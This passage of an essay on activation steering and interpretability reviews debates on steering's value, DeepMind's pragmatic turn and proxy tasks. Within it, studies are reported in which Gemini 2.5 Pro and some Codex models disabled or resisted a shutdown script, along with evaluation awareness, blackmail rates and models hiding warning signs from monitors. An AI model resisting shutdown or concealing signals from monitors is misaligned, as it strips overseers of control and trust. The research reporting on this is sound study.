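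Steering can also test an explanation. Barez and colleagues imagine an automated agent that investigates whether a model has a hidden gender bias. The agent trains a probe to see whether the activations contain information about gender. If they do, it uses the probe's direction as a steering vector and checks whether steering changes the model's answers.

Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, go further and argue that researchers must be able to intervene successfully on a model before they can interpret it. For example, they try to change a model's wrong answer to the prompt "Rome is in" from "France" to "Italy" just by scaling a few activation vectors. This seems too strict as a general requirement, since Arad and colleagues' feature for the word "primary" was easy to interpret but useless for steering. A successful intervention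 isn't enough to interpret a model either, since Wang and Veitch could make a model more truthful by editing randomly chosen heads.

This view's weak point is its assumption that understanding a model helps to control it. Hase and colleagues found that locating a fact in a model barely helped them choose which layer to edit. Function vectors support the view better, because they steer well when a few attention heads carry out most of the computation.

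*Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations* proposes skipping the first step of the pipeline. Ordinary steering can only push along directions the model happened to learn. The researchers instead reserve 16 of the 3,072 entries in the residual stream and train the model to use them as on-off flags for the concepts in its text. The model comes to depend on these flags, so changing one changes what it writes. This method requires no reverse engineering because the researchers decide in advance what each flag means.

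### Engineering without explanation

In a LessWrong thread, *Activation vectors are really, really cool*, a participant asked for the "theory of impact" of steering research, meaning how it would reduce the risks from AI. They wondered whether the hope was perfect control, extra time to solve the problem, or a better theory of how networks work.

One respondent saw steering as a tool that makes models more truthful and less sycophantic, with benefits that add to those of prompting and fine-tuning. If the results held up, the respondent expected steering to become as standard as key-value caching, which makes language models run faster. On this view, alignment is a quantitative engineering problem, and a tool can be valuable without giving perfect control or explaining anything.

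A sceptic replied that the recent work was probably good on balance but did little to reduce the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI. Well-run training on human feedback already produces behaviour that looks good to human raters on average. Another method can improve on it only when training fails to discover the best behaviour or when the raters misjudge what they see. Steering would therefore have to learn from fewer examples, or generalise better from cases people can judge to cases they can't. The sceptic asked which of these supporters of steering were predicting.

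The Gemini project tested whether steering allows learning from fewer examples, but the vector's early advantage over a prompt did not last. The work on evaluation awareness is better evidence for steering, because human raters have no obvious way to make a model believe that a test is real. It also falls outside the sceptic's two situations, because it aimed to measure behaviour that ordinary tests missed, not to train better behaviour.

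The sceptic did think steering vectors could be as promising as other interpretability work if researchers used them, much like activation patching, to find out what algorithm a model runs. The sceptic had not seen anyone do this, but Cheng and colleagues have since done something close to it.

Another respondent argued that adding a vector is safer than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may build unknown new circuits, whereas adding a vector activates a mechanism the model already has, so developers know that the model has learned nothing new. This argument holds only if the vector stands for a single concept. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* reports widespread side effects, which suggest that many vectors do not. The argument also shows how hard it is to separate engineering from explanation, because the case for safe control depends on a claim about what the vector represents.

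### Pragmatic interpretability

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had given up trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had steered Othello-GPT in early 2023. Introducing an interview with Nanda, Wiblin reports that Nanda now considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

Nanda and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, propose judging research by "proxy tasks". These are tasks that researchers can measure on today's models and that track progress towards a larger goal, such as detecting a future model's hidden aims. They recommend trying the simplest methods first, including prompting and steering, and using complicated ones only when those fail.

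The team drew this lesson partly from its own work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). For much of 2024, it tried to make them reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer features, but it could not say what a given improvement was worth. It learned more from testing specific predictions. For example, the team had expected classifiers built on SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this was largely false. It then moved effort away from SAEs, although it still considers them useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

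The team's study of shutdown shows that a pragmatic investigation may need only simple methods, with no analysis of activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems in a simulated computer and had learned that it would be shut down before finishing. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied.

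Nanda and colleagues ask whether all this is still mechanistic interpretability and answer no. They call work "mechanistic" if it uses a model's internals and "interpretability" if it tries to understand the model, which gives four combinations:

| | Tries to understand the model | Has another aim |
|---|---|---|
| Uses internals | Tracing a circuit | Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 against evaluation awareness |
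| Does not use internals | Reading a model's written reasoning | Most machine learning |

They once worked only in the top left cell but now also work in the top right and bottom left. This classification is clearer than the top-down and bottom-up labels because it separates the tool from the purpose. The same vector can belong in either top cell, depending on what the researcher wants to find out.

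The Claude experiment is also the team's main example of its approach. According to the summary of the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), given the day after the announcement, simple steering worked better than complex methods. The written post says only that SAEs did not beat steering. The post's claim is closer to Anthropic's results, in which subtracting one SAE feature had among the largest effects in the automated audits.

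### Does success on a proxy carry over?

Proxy tasks can be misleading. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only open admissions such as "I should lie now", and so could score perfectly on a benchmark while missing every strategic lie. Their shutdown study also had a problem, since the research organisation Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown despite the clearer instruction.

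Joshi and colleagues argue that causal inference can help specify when success on a proxy should generalise. They compare the problem to two iron filings that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet, because only one is magnetised. Similarly, two steering vectors might both stop a model from mentioning tests in 100 invented scenarios, and so score the same on the proxy, even if one removes the model's recognition of tests and the other only its tendency to mention them. A researcher who expects the result to hold elsewhere needs a reason to think that the vector acts on the right variable and that this variable works the same way in the new setting.

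Causal representation learning offers mathematical guarantees about which variables a method can recover. These guarantees don't depend on the size of the model, but they do depend on assumptions about the data, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the practical question is whether those assumptions hold in deployment. Their advice would matter less if simple methods kept working from one generation of models to the next without any causal account. The Gemini project and the unrelated control vectors that changed GLM-5's rate of blackmail suggest that the record of steering so far supports their advice.

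The two sides are closer than they may seem. Joshi and colleagues present their tools as complementary to the pragmatic approach, and Nanda and colleagues accept a proxy task as simple as predicting the effect of an intervention. Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, rejects this middle ground and wants researchers to commit either to understanding the machine or to improving a metric.

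*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) defends the goal that Nanda's team gave up. Gao compares pragmatic methods to fixing a program by switching settings until the error disappears. The fix may work, but the programmer doesn't know when it will stop working. Gao also sees progress. A well-known 2022 circuit for the simple task of choosing the right name in a sentence contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

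To achieve this, Gao's team had to train new models with unusually sparse connections, so the result does not yet show that anyone can explain an existing model this simply. Gao also says that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation. Barez and colleagues give the example of small networks trained on group operations, a topic in algebra. Researchers published an explanation of the networks' algorithm in 2023, others called it incomplete and replaced it in 2024, and a third team found both explanations incomplete in 2025. If even these small networks need three attempts, a full account of a commercial model is very far off.

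Readers of Gao's post disagreed about whether that matters. One argued that no one could keep all the detail of a large model in mind, and that networks often compensate when researchers remove a part, which makes even approximate explanations fragile. Another thought pragmatic methods can ultimately achieve less. If developers train a model to remove a warning sign they found in its activations, it may learn to hide the sign, and a deeper understanding would give them more ways to notice and correct this.

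In the May 2026 position paper *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues, including Saphra and Wiegreffe, propose judging interpretability by whether its insights lead people to take useful actions they would not otherwise have taken. They count steering at run time among these actions and ask researchers to show that a method beats prompting and fine-tuning. One of their examples is representation fine-tuning, which was inspired by interpretability findings and includes LoReFT, the method that outscored LoRA on AxBench. CAA fits their definition less well because it requires no prior insight into the particular model.
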